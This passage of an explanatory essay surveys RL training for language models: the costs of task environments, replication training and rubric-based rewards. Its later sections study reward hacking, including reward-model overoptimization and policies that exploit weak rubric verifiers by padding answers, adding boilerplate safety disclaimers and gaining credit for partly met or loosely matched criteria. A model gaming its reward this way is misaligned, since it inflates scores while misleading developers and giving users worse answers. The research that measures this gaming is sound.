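If a field needs 1,000 tasks, in line with Toner's guess, and each task costs $1,000, then one field costs $1.3 million, including $300,000 for the software. If office work consists of 100 broad fields, such as "personal assistant", the total is $130 million, which a large lab could easily afford.

If each broad field splits into 50 narrow ones, such as booking a flight, there are 5,000 fields, and building the tasks and software for all of them costs $6.5 billion. Training on the resulting five million tasks would cost another $12 billion, at Mechanize's figure of $2,400 per task. But narrow fields could share software, and each might need fewer tasks. With 100 tasks per narrow field and one set of software for each group of 50, the building cost falls to $530 million. The total therefore again depends on transfer, or how much an agent that can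 book flights still has to learn before it can schedule meetings.

Mehta and colleagues' experiment suggests that fields can be fairly broad. They trained GLM 4.6, a Chinese model with 357 billion parameters, on a single pass through their 1,000 support tasks. Its pass rate on 150 new tasks in the same simulated company rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also improved by 7.4% on a benchmark of retail customer service, 6.8% on long tasks across many applications, and 4.5% on making several software calls at once. If these are percentage points, the spillover ratios are between about 0.4 and 0.65, much higher than for training on mathematics and testing on non-reasoning tasks. However, all the tests involve software tools, so while they show that a field is broader than a support desk, they provide little evidence about work such as legal argument. The team works for Surge AI, which sells RL environments.

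Building tasks automatically could lower the cost instead. Jeong and Yoon had language models build 4,783 simulated businesses in 14 industries. After training in them, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 12.3 to 15.7 on a benchmark of enterprise tasks and from 45.9 to 56.0 on the 2026 AIME. The gain was larger in mathematics than in business, so the model may have learned more about working carefully than about running a company. But ten points on a 30-question exam is only three more correct answers. Jeong and Yoon also trained a larger model to write such simulations. Its success rate on new business scenarios rose from 3.3% to 83.3%, but success meant that the simulated business ran, which doesn't show that a model would learn much from it.

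Adding more environments of the same kind eventually stops helping. According to Zhang, the average score in one project roughly doubled as the number of environments grew from zero to a few hundred, then levelled off. *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study of agents trained with RL, found that generalization to new domains correlated with how much information the agent had to process and how complex its planning had to be. Both findings favour Mechanize's view that task quality matters more than quantity, although neither shows that people must write the tasks by hand.

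### Copying existing software

Mechanize had also proposed a way to get many difficult tasks without inventing each one. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, compare RL in 2025 with language models before GPT-3, which developers had to tune separately for each job. GPT-3 could do new jobs after seeing a few examples because its pretraining was so broad. They expect RL to produce similar flexibility once models train in thousands of varied environments.

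Barnett and colleagues measure the amount of material needed by how long people would take to do the tasks. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 math problems, which at five minutes each is roughly six years of continuous work. A run with a thousand times as much RL compute, comparable to the largest pretraining runs, would need about 6,000 years of tasks if developers repeated each one as often as DeepSeek did. Barnett and colleagues round this to 10,000 years, or about 11 million tasks if each takes a person eight hours. At $1,000 per task, writing them all by hand would cost $11 billion, about ten times what Anthropic reportedly discussed spending in a year.

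Their solution is replication training, in which the model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write a new program that behaves identically. Early tasks could be small command-line tools, and later ones could be websites, professional software and games. A verifier can check the new program by running it and the original on the same inputs and comparing the results. A large replication task takes sustained work, and a single uncorrected mistake can spoil the result, so the model has to follow instructions exactly and catch its own errors.

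Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that good tests are still hard to write and that programmers rarely need an exact copy of existing software. They also doubt that the method would automate all work. They expect it to produce AI systems that are excellent at programming but not necessarily competent at management or at planning outside software.

That doubt is reasonable, because the specification settles what to build before the model starts, so the model gets no practice at deciding what is worth building. The method also works only where identical behaviour is the right standard. It might extend to financial models in spreadsheets, where a verifier could change the inputs and compare the outputs. Legal briefs wouldn't suit it, because two excellent briefs for the same client can make different arguments, so a brief shouldn't earn extra credit for matching the original.

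### Slow results and disputed ones

Mechanize announced at its launch that it would simulate everything people do at work, including long tasks without clear criteria for success. Jacob Buckman, the founder of Manifest AI, was less hopeful in Barber's 2025 collection because he thought most real-world domains have neither cheap simulations nor clear criteria for success.

Work with slow results is hard to train on because RL learns from an attempt only when it is over. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that even in software, a model may write thousands or millions of tokens before it gets a signal to learn from. In biology, Kourabi and Patel estimate that one experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars, and many take days. At $1,000 each, 64 attempts at one task would cost $64,000. Some companies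 are building automated laboratories to run such experiments, using simulations to eliminate weak ideas first. This could work for experiments that robots can finish overnight. But if a result takes six months, 100 successive updates would take 50 years, however many experiments run in parallel.

Developers could instead use past decisions, where they already know how the chosen experiment turned out. But if the model picks an experiment that the scientists rejected, there is no result to score it with. The model may also have read about the outcome during pretraining, so it can answer correctly without using any judgment. These problems make research taste hard to train even with a large archive of finished projects. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, a conference talk, contrasts rapid gains in mathematics and code with limited progress in research planning and strategic decisions, where checks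 are weak or arrive late.

A fast check doesn't help when experts disagree about the right answer. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a keyboard on day 31, one day after the deadline, having spent two weeks in hospital. One support manager would refuse, and another would approve the refund to keep a loyal customer. The environment's author has to choose which decision the correct final database should reflect, and training then rewards the model for agreeing with the author. The problem is much worse in hiring or legal strategy, where such choices make up most of the work.

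## Rewards for work that has no checkable answer

Two support managers who disagree about the refund on day 31 would probably still agree on most of the criteria for a good reply, such as stating the decision clearly, giving the reason, acknowledging the hospital stay and not inventing a policy. Developers can put these criteria in a rubric and use the weighted total as the reward, even though no program can determine which reply is correct.

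### From a list of criteria to a reward

Let $w_i$ be the weight of desired criterion $i$ and $v_j$ the weight of fault $j$. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the response meets the criterion, and $a_j$ be 1 if it avoids the fault. Otherwise they are 0. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i + \sum_j v_j a_j}{\sum_i w_i + \sum_j v_j}$$

For the reply to the customer, suppose the weights are 5 for stating the decision, 3 for the reason and 2 for acknowledging the hospital stay, and inventing a policy is a fault with a weight of 4. The total is 14. A reply that leaves out the reason but invents nothing scores

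$$\frac{5 + 2 + 4}{14} = \frac{11}{14} \approx 0.79$$

A reply that meets all three criteria but invents a policy scores 10/14, or about 0.71, so training would favour the first reply. If only a perfect reply could pass, both would fail and the model would learn nothing from them.

The ranking depends on the weights. If inventing a policy had a weight of 2, the reply with the invented policy would score 10/12 and the other 9/12, so training would favour the invented policy. Because the formula gives credit for avoiding faults, even a blank reply scores 4/14 with the original weights.

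### Who writes and applies the rubrics

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used language models both to write the rubrics and to judge the answers. They collected about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number in science. For each prompt, GPT-4o or o3-mini read a reference answer and wrote a rubric with seven or eight criteria on average, labelling each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. In the version that uses the formula above, these labels had weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, answered each prompt 16 times, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

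One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard calculation gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, to avoid overcorrecting. An answer that calculated 780 correctly and recommended the full dose would lose credit for the dose, for not explaining partial correction and for not warning about overcorrection. It could still earn 2.7 of the rubric's 5.3 points, about half the reward. Training would push the model towards the safer dose only if some of its other answers recommended that dose.

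Gunjal and colleagues got their best results from a different version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one overall score from 1 to 10. Compared with training on scores from a judge that had no rubric, this version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond. The rubric version was only slightly better than using a judge that had a reference answer but no rubric. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of that gain may reflect its biases as a grader. GPQA-Diamond is multiple choice, so the smaller gain there is more trustworthy, although the team had chosen the science prompts to match its subjects.

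A smaller experiment shows how much the reference answers contribute. The team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8 |
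| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

A reference answer alone or a rubric alone added about eight points, and a rubric written from a reference answer added twelve. Gunjal and colleagues claim that even their weakest rubric method clearly beats a judge given only a reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points. More importantly, human-written rubrics were no better than those a model wrote from a reference answer. So experts may not need to write the rubrics, though someone, or a stronger model, still has to supply good reference answers.

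The weight labels and pitfalls made little difference. Removing the labels raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2. The team suspects that models write poor pitfalls because anticipating the most serious mistakes takes experience in a field. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9. The choice of model to write the rubrics also mattered less than one might expect. When rubrics were written without reference answers, GPT-4o's led to a score of 34.2, and those by a model with 7 billion parameters led to 31.9.

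These experiments covered only medicine and science. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) used thousands of rubrics to train on a wider range of open-ended tasks, and report gains in creativity and writing without a loss in reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes one study in which combining rubrics with automatic checks worked better than using either alone, and another that used rubrics in mathematics to penalise faulty steps that a check of the final answer would miss. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, however, a mixture did worse on chat than chat prompts alone, so the benefit of mixing probably depends on the tasks and rewards.

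### Writing the rubric after reading the answers

A rubric written in advance can't separate two answers that meet all its criteria. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, have the judge read two answers, list how they differ and only then write weighted criteria about those differences. On each criterion $k$, the judge gives a verdict $v_k$ from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to +2 (much better). A program then combines the verdicts:

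$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a grader compares two legal briefs on clarity of argument (weight 5), use of precedent (3) and style (2). The first is slightly clearer (+1), much weaker on precedent (−2) and equal in style (0). Its score is (5 − 6 + 0)/10 = −0.1, so the second brief wins narrowly. Developers can see that precedent decided the result, which they couldn't see from a reward model's single number.

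The judge follows a written guide on how to choose criteria and which faults to treat as unacceptable. A model proposes edits to the general part of the guide, and a search keeps the versions that lead the judge to agree most often with people's choices on about 2,000 pairs of answers. Specialists can then study the judge's mistakes and edit the part for their own field. Neither step retrains the judge. Separate programs check properties such as length and format, and developers can use them to reject an answer outright.

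Jia and colleagues at Alibaba report that their system scores higher than strong open reward models and specially trained judges on four reward-model benchmarks. These benchmarks test whether a judge can pick the better of two existing answers, but not whether it stays reliable when judging answers from a model trained against it. The team also used the system in place of a reward model in RL and reports consistent gains, which is more direct evidence that it works as a reward.

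### Comparing stories with each other

Comparisons suit writing because a reader can often say which of two stories is better without being able to say whether either deserves a 7 or an 8. But comparing every pair in a group of 16 answers takes 120 comparisons. *Writing-Zero* (2025), which Jia and colleagues build on, instead picks one answer at random from the group and compares the other 15 with it. The model being trained writes this reference answer too, so the standard rises as the model improves.

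*Rubric Curriculum RL* compares every pair of stories in a group of eight. A story's reward on one criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats. The judge is a frozen copy of the model from before training, so the method needs no stronger model or human preference labels.

This depends on the generation-verification gap, a model's ability to recognise better work than it can reliably produce. To test for the gap in fiction, the team had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B write several stories for each prompt and pick the best. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, preferred the chosen stories to ordinary ones more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from and was larger for Qwen3-8B.

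### Introducing criteria one at a time

Instead of applying the full list from the start, *Rubric Curriculum RL* begins with one criterion, such as plot coherence, and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. With three criteria, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A story that beats six of the other seven on the newest criterion and three of the seven on each earlier one has a reward of

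$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{6}{7} + \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{3}{7} + \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{3}{7} = \frac{9}{14} \approx 0.64$$

The team chose 100 steps because longer training on one criterion began to make the stories worse overall.

They then trained Qwen3-4B with and without each part of the method. In the table, the fiction score is how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's, and the health score is the improvement on HealthBench. The fiction and health results come from separate training runs:

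| Reward | Fiction win rate | HealthBench gain |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria at once, absolute scores | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| All criteria at once, comparisons | 69.6% | not reported |
| One criterion at a time, absolute scores | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| One criterion at a time, comparisons | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Most of the gain comes from comparisons in fiction and from adding the criteria gradually in health. The team says this is because a judge can tell from one response whether it lists a treatment's side effects, but needs a second story to judge whether a plot is clear. The order of the criteria didn't seem to matter much, since three random orders gave fiction win rates between 73.9% and 81.0%.

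The health runs used the same 13 general criteria for every prompt. On the full HealthBench set, this worked about as well as using rubrics written for each prompt, which gained 13.5%. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed general list did worse than prompt-specific rubrics, but their list contained items such as "the response is concise", while *Rubric Curriculum RL* derived its 13 criteria from HealthBench's own grading rubrics. It is unclear how well the method would work in a field without thousands of expert-written criteria to summarise.

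### Reasoning before an open-ended answer

Developers can also keep an ordinary reward model and have the model they are training reason at length before it answers, as models do on mathematics problems. The reward model scores only the answer. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) tests this method, called reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT). The researchers trained models on about 7,500 real user requests. In the main experiments, the models first learned to imitate reasoning and answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written for 6,000 other prompts. For each model, the researchers trained a second one with the same prompts and reward model but no reasoning.

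These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. WildBench and AlpacaEval 2 test general chat, and MMLU-Redux tests knowledge. WildBench scores can range from −100 to 100, and the others from 0 to 100:

| | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Creative writing | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −7.0 | 32.1 | 55.0 | 70.0 |
| After imitation, with reasoning | 14.3 | 34.5 | 78.7 | 70.6 |
| After RL, without reasoning | 42.0 | 45.6 | 83.6 | 71.7 |
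| After RL, with reasoning | 50.4 | 58.7 | 84.3 | 70.0 |

On the two chat benchmarks, the reward model produced scores 8 and 13 points higher with reasoning than without it. Reasoning hardly affected creative writing, where about 24 of the 29 points gained came from imitating Gemini. For another model, trained from the raw Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning lowered the creative writing score from 84.2 to 80.9. The results support reasoning before chat answers but give little evidence that it would improve creative writing.

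Results outside chat were mixed. The model trained from the raw Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.3 on MMLU-Redux with reasoning and 72.8 without it. In the team's tests, models that had learned long reasoning from mathematics problems scored 10 to 25 points lower on chat and creative writing than the models in this experiment. Learning to reason at length on mathematics was therefore not enough for these tasks, which is consistent with Yin and colleagues' results.

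### Checking answers against a reference text

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* describes a reward that needs no judge during training. For each prompt, GPT-4o-mini identifies the key points in good reference answers and picks out keywords for each point. The keywords make up about 15% of the text. GPT-4o-mini also writes short Python programs that check for features of the reference such as its length and formatting. Training then rewards an answer equally for containing the keywords and for passing the checks.

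For each key point, a program finds the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. It divides the length of that sequence by the number of keyword matches in whichever text has more. Suppose a reference reply to a customer mentions "refund", "original card" and "five days", in that order. An answer that mentions "original card", then "refund", then "five days" has two keywords in the right order, so it scores 2/3. An answer that promises "your money back" gets no credit for "refund". To allow for some variation, the method uses three references per prompt and takes the best match for each key point.

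The team trained raw Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 prompts and compared the method with a reward model, a rubric judge and imitation. The scores are averages over five benchmarks of chat and instruction following:

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Imitation, 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Imitation, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| RL with a rubric judge | 28.3 | 37.2 |
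| RL with a reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| RL with keywords and style checks | 31.1 | 39.8 |

Keyword matching did better than both the rubric judge and the reward model, although it misses paraphrases. It beat imitation with ten times as much data by only about one point, an advantage the paper calls substantial. On AlpacaEval 2, the smaller model trained with keyword matching scored lower than the one that imitated 100,000 examples. The method's main attraction is that its checks take little computing time, adding less than 1% to that of a run with random rewards.

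The same training raised the raw 7-billion-parameter model's average on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming from 74.9 to 78.2. A version that already followed instructions improved only from 82.4 to 82.6, so most of the raw model's gain probably came from learning to answer properly, as it did in the transfer experiments.

Researchers have also used published stories as references. The model plans the next chapter, and the reward rises with how much the plan helps a language model predict the chapter the author wrote. This can reward a good idea that shares no keywords with the original. But a plan for a different and equally good chapter gets little reward, because the reward measures how well the plan anticipates one author's choices. For chat, *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* tested a related reward, the probability that the model assigns to the reference answer.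 This reward produced averages of 27.5 and 36.7, slightly lower than with a reward model.

### Turning preferences into multiple-choice questions

*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) changes the task instead of the reward. It uses about 20,000 prompts from existing preference data, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The model sees both responses in random order, reasons about them and chooses A or B. A program can check the choice against the recorded preference.

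When the team trained a model only on these questions, its responses became much shorter, probably because it was practising how to choose rather than how to write. So the team added ordinary training with a reward model on about 1,000 prompts, at a tenth of the weight.

The method raised the seven-benchmark average of a 14-billion-parameter model that already reasoned before answering from 32.7 to 40.8. Training with a reward model alone, on a similar number of prompts, raised it to 37.5. Nearly three-quarters of this 3.3-point advantage came from AlpacaEval 2 and a creative writing benchmark. The advantage was 1.75 points when both methods used the same source of prompts, and 2.3 points for a smaller reasoning model. For a model that didn't reason first, the advantage was 0.5 points, and the AlpacaEval 2 score was lower than with the reward model alone.

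Information in the preference data that the reward-model runs didn't have could explain the difference. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model directly to favour the preferred responses over the rejected ones, but its average reached only 33.8. Practice at judging responses therefore seems to have made the model better at writing them, although the small amount of reward-model training must also have contributed.

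This is evidence of transfer from a task with an answer key to tasks without one. But choosing the better of two stories is much closer to writing a story than solving an equation is. The method also needs a record of which response someone preferred, and it treats that preference as correct. If annotators liked confident answers too much, the model would learn to choose them.

### Looking for the most likely fault

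In a rubric average, good points can compensate for bad ones. That is a poor standard for a biography, where one invented crime would ruin an otherwise excellent text. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, count a response as correct only if it meets every criterion. If $R(a,c)$ is 1 when response $a$ meets criterion $c$ and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$\min_{c} R(a, c)$$

Checking every criterion would be slow, and a computer program has endless possible tests. The team therefore trains a second model, the critic, to name the one thing most likely to be wrong. In a biography of Michael Jackson, it might pick a date, which an external verifier checks against Wikipedia. If the date is wrong, the critic earns 1 and the writer 0, and if it is right, the rewards are reversed. As the writer makes fewer obvious mistakes, the critic has to learn to find less obvious ones.

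The team trained Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies of 120 people and tested it on 50 others:

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65% | none |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72% | none |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 87% | 439,000 |
| Checking one suspected fault | 24.3 | 3.0 | 89% | 77,000 |

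The critic's main benefit is efficiency, since checking every fact was nearly as accurate but took more than five times as many checks. In programming, the critic proposes a test that the code may fail. Training this way on 2,000 problems raised a model's average over several benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2, compared with 52.3 when using a fixed set of tests on about 22,000 problems.

The method depends on a reliable verifier. When Wu and colleagues replaced the verifier's decisions with random ones in a run with a smaller model, the share of correct facts fell slightly below its starting level. They expect the approach to work for stories too, but a verifier can't use an encyclopedia to check whether an ending is moving. A language model would have to judge that, and its mistakes would become part of the reward. The approach is better suited to the factual part of open-ended work, such as whether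 a legal brief quotes a statute correctly or whether a cited source supports a claim in a research report.

### What people supply and how the methods were tested

None of these methods needs a person to grade each answer during training. They move the human work to an earlier stage, or use work that people did for another purpose:

| Source | What decides the reward | What the method needs beforehand | Main tests |
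|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | a judge with a rubric for each prompt | reference answers | medical conversations with a model judge, science questions with an answer key |
| Jia and colleagues | a judge that writes criteria for each pair | a written guide and about 2,000 pairs labelled by people | benchmarks for judges, then RL |
| *Rubric Curriculum RL* | comparisons by a copy of the original model | a list of criteria written by hand | fiction with model judges and human readers, medical conversations with a model judge |
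| Bhaskar and colleagues | a reward model | human preference data, examples of reasoning from a stronger model | chat and writing with model judges, knowledge with answer keys |
| *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* | keywords and style checks | reference answers | chat with model judges, other subjects with automatic checks |
| Zhang and colleagues | an answer key for which response is better | about 20,000 recorded preferences and a reward model | chat and writing with model judges, instruction following |
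| Wu and colleagues | a verifier that checks one suspected fault | a trusted source of facts, or a way to run tests | biographies checked against Wikipedia, code checked with tests |

The gains can't be compared across papers because the starting models, benchmarks and judges differ. Only some of the experiments measured transfer to other fields. Bhaskar and colleagues found mixed effects on knowledge. Keyword rewards clearly improved performance in other subjects for raw models, but hardly at all for finished ones. The fiction and health results in *Rubric Curriculum RL* come from training in each field, so they show that the method works in both but not whether skill in one transfers to the other.

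The human test in that paper is the best evidence that people notice the improvement. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories by the trained and original versions of Qwen3-4B, in random order. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on about 71% of the comparisons. On a separate creative writing benchmark, the trained model won 69% of comparisons judged by GPT-5.2, 65% judged by DeepSeek V3.2 and 59% judged by Claude 4.5 Opus. The improvement did not show up when Claude instead scored the stories against that benchmark's rubric, where the trained model got 40.0 and the original got 40.8.

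The annotators compared the trained model only with the original, so the claim that the new method beats a fixed rubric still rests on model judges. GPT-5.2 chose the new method's stories in 71% of direct comparisons. With the same judge, the 4-billion-parameter model's win rate against Qwen3-8B rose from 12% before training to 40% after. By this rough measure, training improved the model's fiction somewhat less than switching to a model twice its size would have.

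Forecasters also need to know how long such gains can continue. In fiction, the model kept improving for about 1,300 steps, whereas training with a fixed rubric levelled off within a few hundred. At 100 steps per criterion, 1,300 steps require 13 criteria, and a run as long as DeepSeek's 10,400 steps would require 104. The method has no automatic way to find more criteria, so someone would have to think of 104 separate qualities of good fiction that a small model can recognise. The later ones would probably matter less than plot and character.

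Longer tasks could use more criteria. *Rubric Curriculum RL* proposes, but does not test, training a research agent first to gather sources, then to combine them, and finally to write the report, with new criteria at each stage. Adding criteria would also increase the number of judgments. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so 13 criteria require 364 judgments per prompt, and 104 criteria would require 2,912. A verifier needs only eight checks for eight answers to a mathematics problem. The paper suggests reducing the number of judgments by running tournaments instead of comparing every pair.

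## How models learn to satisfy a rubric without doing better work

However many criteria a rubric has, more training helps only while the model's work improves along with its score. How far training can improve open-ended work therefore depends on how long it can continue before scores rise without the work getting better, and on whether developers can delay that point.

### Over-optimized reward models

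Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this separation for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed more labels than people could reasonably supply, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. They trained other reward models on its labels, then optimized language models against these imperfect copies. The gold score at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, but it fell with further optimization.

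Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to this relationship:

$$\text{gain in real quality} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and $K$ is how far training may move the language model, measured as KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, more optimization brings no further gain unless the developer also collects more comparisons. The ceiling on this gain rises very slowly with more comparisons. Going from 300,000 to 3 million raises it by about 9%, and doubling it would take more than $10^{21}$ comparisons.

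The formula fitted closely when a reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. But it assumes that developers choose all the comparisons before training, so it doesn't cover a developer who keeps asking people to compare the model's newest answers.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute the pattern to compression in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Any reward reduces many qualities to one number, so very different answers can get the same score, and training favours whichever kind is easiest to produce. They expect the problem to get worse as models become more capable. A rubric lists the qualities separately, so it compresses them less than a reward model does and might take models longer to exploit.

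### One verifier for training, three judges for evaluation

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this at the data company Scale AI. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and one model acted as the verifier. Three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which had no influence on training, then graded the answers with the same rubrics.

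The runs differed mainly in the verifier. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used as their judge. On answers from the untrained model, it agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields but cost much more to run.

Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit and asked how many of these credits were wrong. For criterion $k$ of prompt $i$, let $N_{ik}$ be 1 if the verifier credits it now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and let $J_{ik}$ be 1 if all three panel judges reject it. With rubric weights $w_{ik}$, the exploitation rate is

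$$\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik} N_{ik} J_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik} N_{ik}}$$

If an answer gains credit for three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the second, the rate is 3/10, or 30%. Because one dissenting judge is enough to excuse a credit, the rate probably understates the errors. The results were:

| Field | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
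| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate of undeserved credit can rise even if the model isn't learning tricks. A verifier makes some mistakes at random, so it wrongly credits a few criteria at every checkpoint, and these mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits when real improvement stops. The panel's scores are clearer evidence that the model was learning tricks. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's score rose from 25% to 38% by step 250 and then slipped to 36%, while the weak verifier's score kept rising almost to the end.

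The medical models' scores on HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded using rubrics written by doctors, followed the same course:

| Training step | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

Under the weak verifier, the score peaked at step 200. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the model then lost a quarter of its gain, although their step-by-step scores show a loss of about a fifth. Under the strong verifier, the score levelled off after about step 300 and stayed near its peak.

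A small difference in accuracy between verifiers had a large effect on training. On answers graded by medical and science experts, the strong verifier scored about 80 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure, about the same as the experts themselves, and the weak one scored about 75. But the models that produced those answers had not been trained against either verifier. RL also reinforces answers that score well because of the verifier's mistakes, so a verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers overstates how reliable it will be as a reward.

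Using a larger model didn't prevent the exploitation. With the weak verifier and medical prompts, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters got better scores from the panel than the 7-billion-parameter model. But their exploitation rates, like the smaller model's, started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Within this range of sizes, exploitation neither increased nor decreased with capability, contrary to the survey's prediction.

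### Three kinds of verifier error

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. The team had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each one and then grouped the descriptions:

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion has several parts, and the verifier accepts an answer that meets only some of them. For example, a criterion requires three items with an explanation of each, and the answer merely names them.
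- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The verifier infers something that the answer never says. An answer might recommend a treatment without giving the reason that the criterion also requires.
- **Loose matches (29.4%).** The verifier accepts a related idea or the right general topic. One criterion requires the statement that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A verifier making this error might accept the statement that blood volume increases.

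The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both, and those proportions barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general weaknesses in how models check rubrics rather than blind spots of one model. If so, a better verifier makes fewer errors but leaves the same kinds for the model being trained to exploit.

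### When the rubric leaves something out

A verifier could apply every criterion correctly and still reward bad answers if the rubric omits something that matters. To test for this, the team compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong verifier to the untrained model's answers on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

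The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This may be because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Those criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that required an answer to be correct or to avoid some fault carried 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add "consult a healthcare provider" to any answer without assessing the risks to the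 patient.

Rubric writers can list the facts a good answer should contain much more easily than all the ways an answer could mislead. The easiest way for a model to satisfy such a rubric is to write more, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats this as a form of overfitting, in which the model fits one imperfect estimate of quality too closely.

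The longer answers contained more false claims, apparently because they contained more claims overall. When the model met more of the content criteria on a given prompt, the number of false claims tended to rise, but the share of claims that were false did not. The 1–7 correctness scale is based on the number of errors, so a long answer can score lower than a short one with the same error rate.

The judges without a rubric weren't neutral either. Their instructions were to rate conciseness as one of five qualities and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes. That is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model, and the team didn't ask doctors or patients which answers they preferred. On HealthBench's conversations, where the answers lengthened less, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts. The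 same training had raised the HealthBench score by about ten points under the doctors' rubrics. There is therefore much stronger evidence that the model became more verbose than that its advice became worse.

A stronger verifier reduced this problem. In GPT-5.4's ratings without a rubric, training with the weak verifier lowered overall quality by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, while training with the strong verifier lowered it by 0.95 and 0.31.

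### Knowing when to stop

Asking three frontier models to grade every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the model's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, had it write ten answers per question, and measured how probable the model found each answer with and without the rubric. With $n$ tokens in answer $o$ to question $x$, and rubric $C$, the difference per token is

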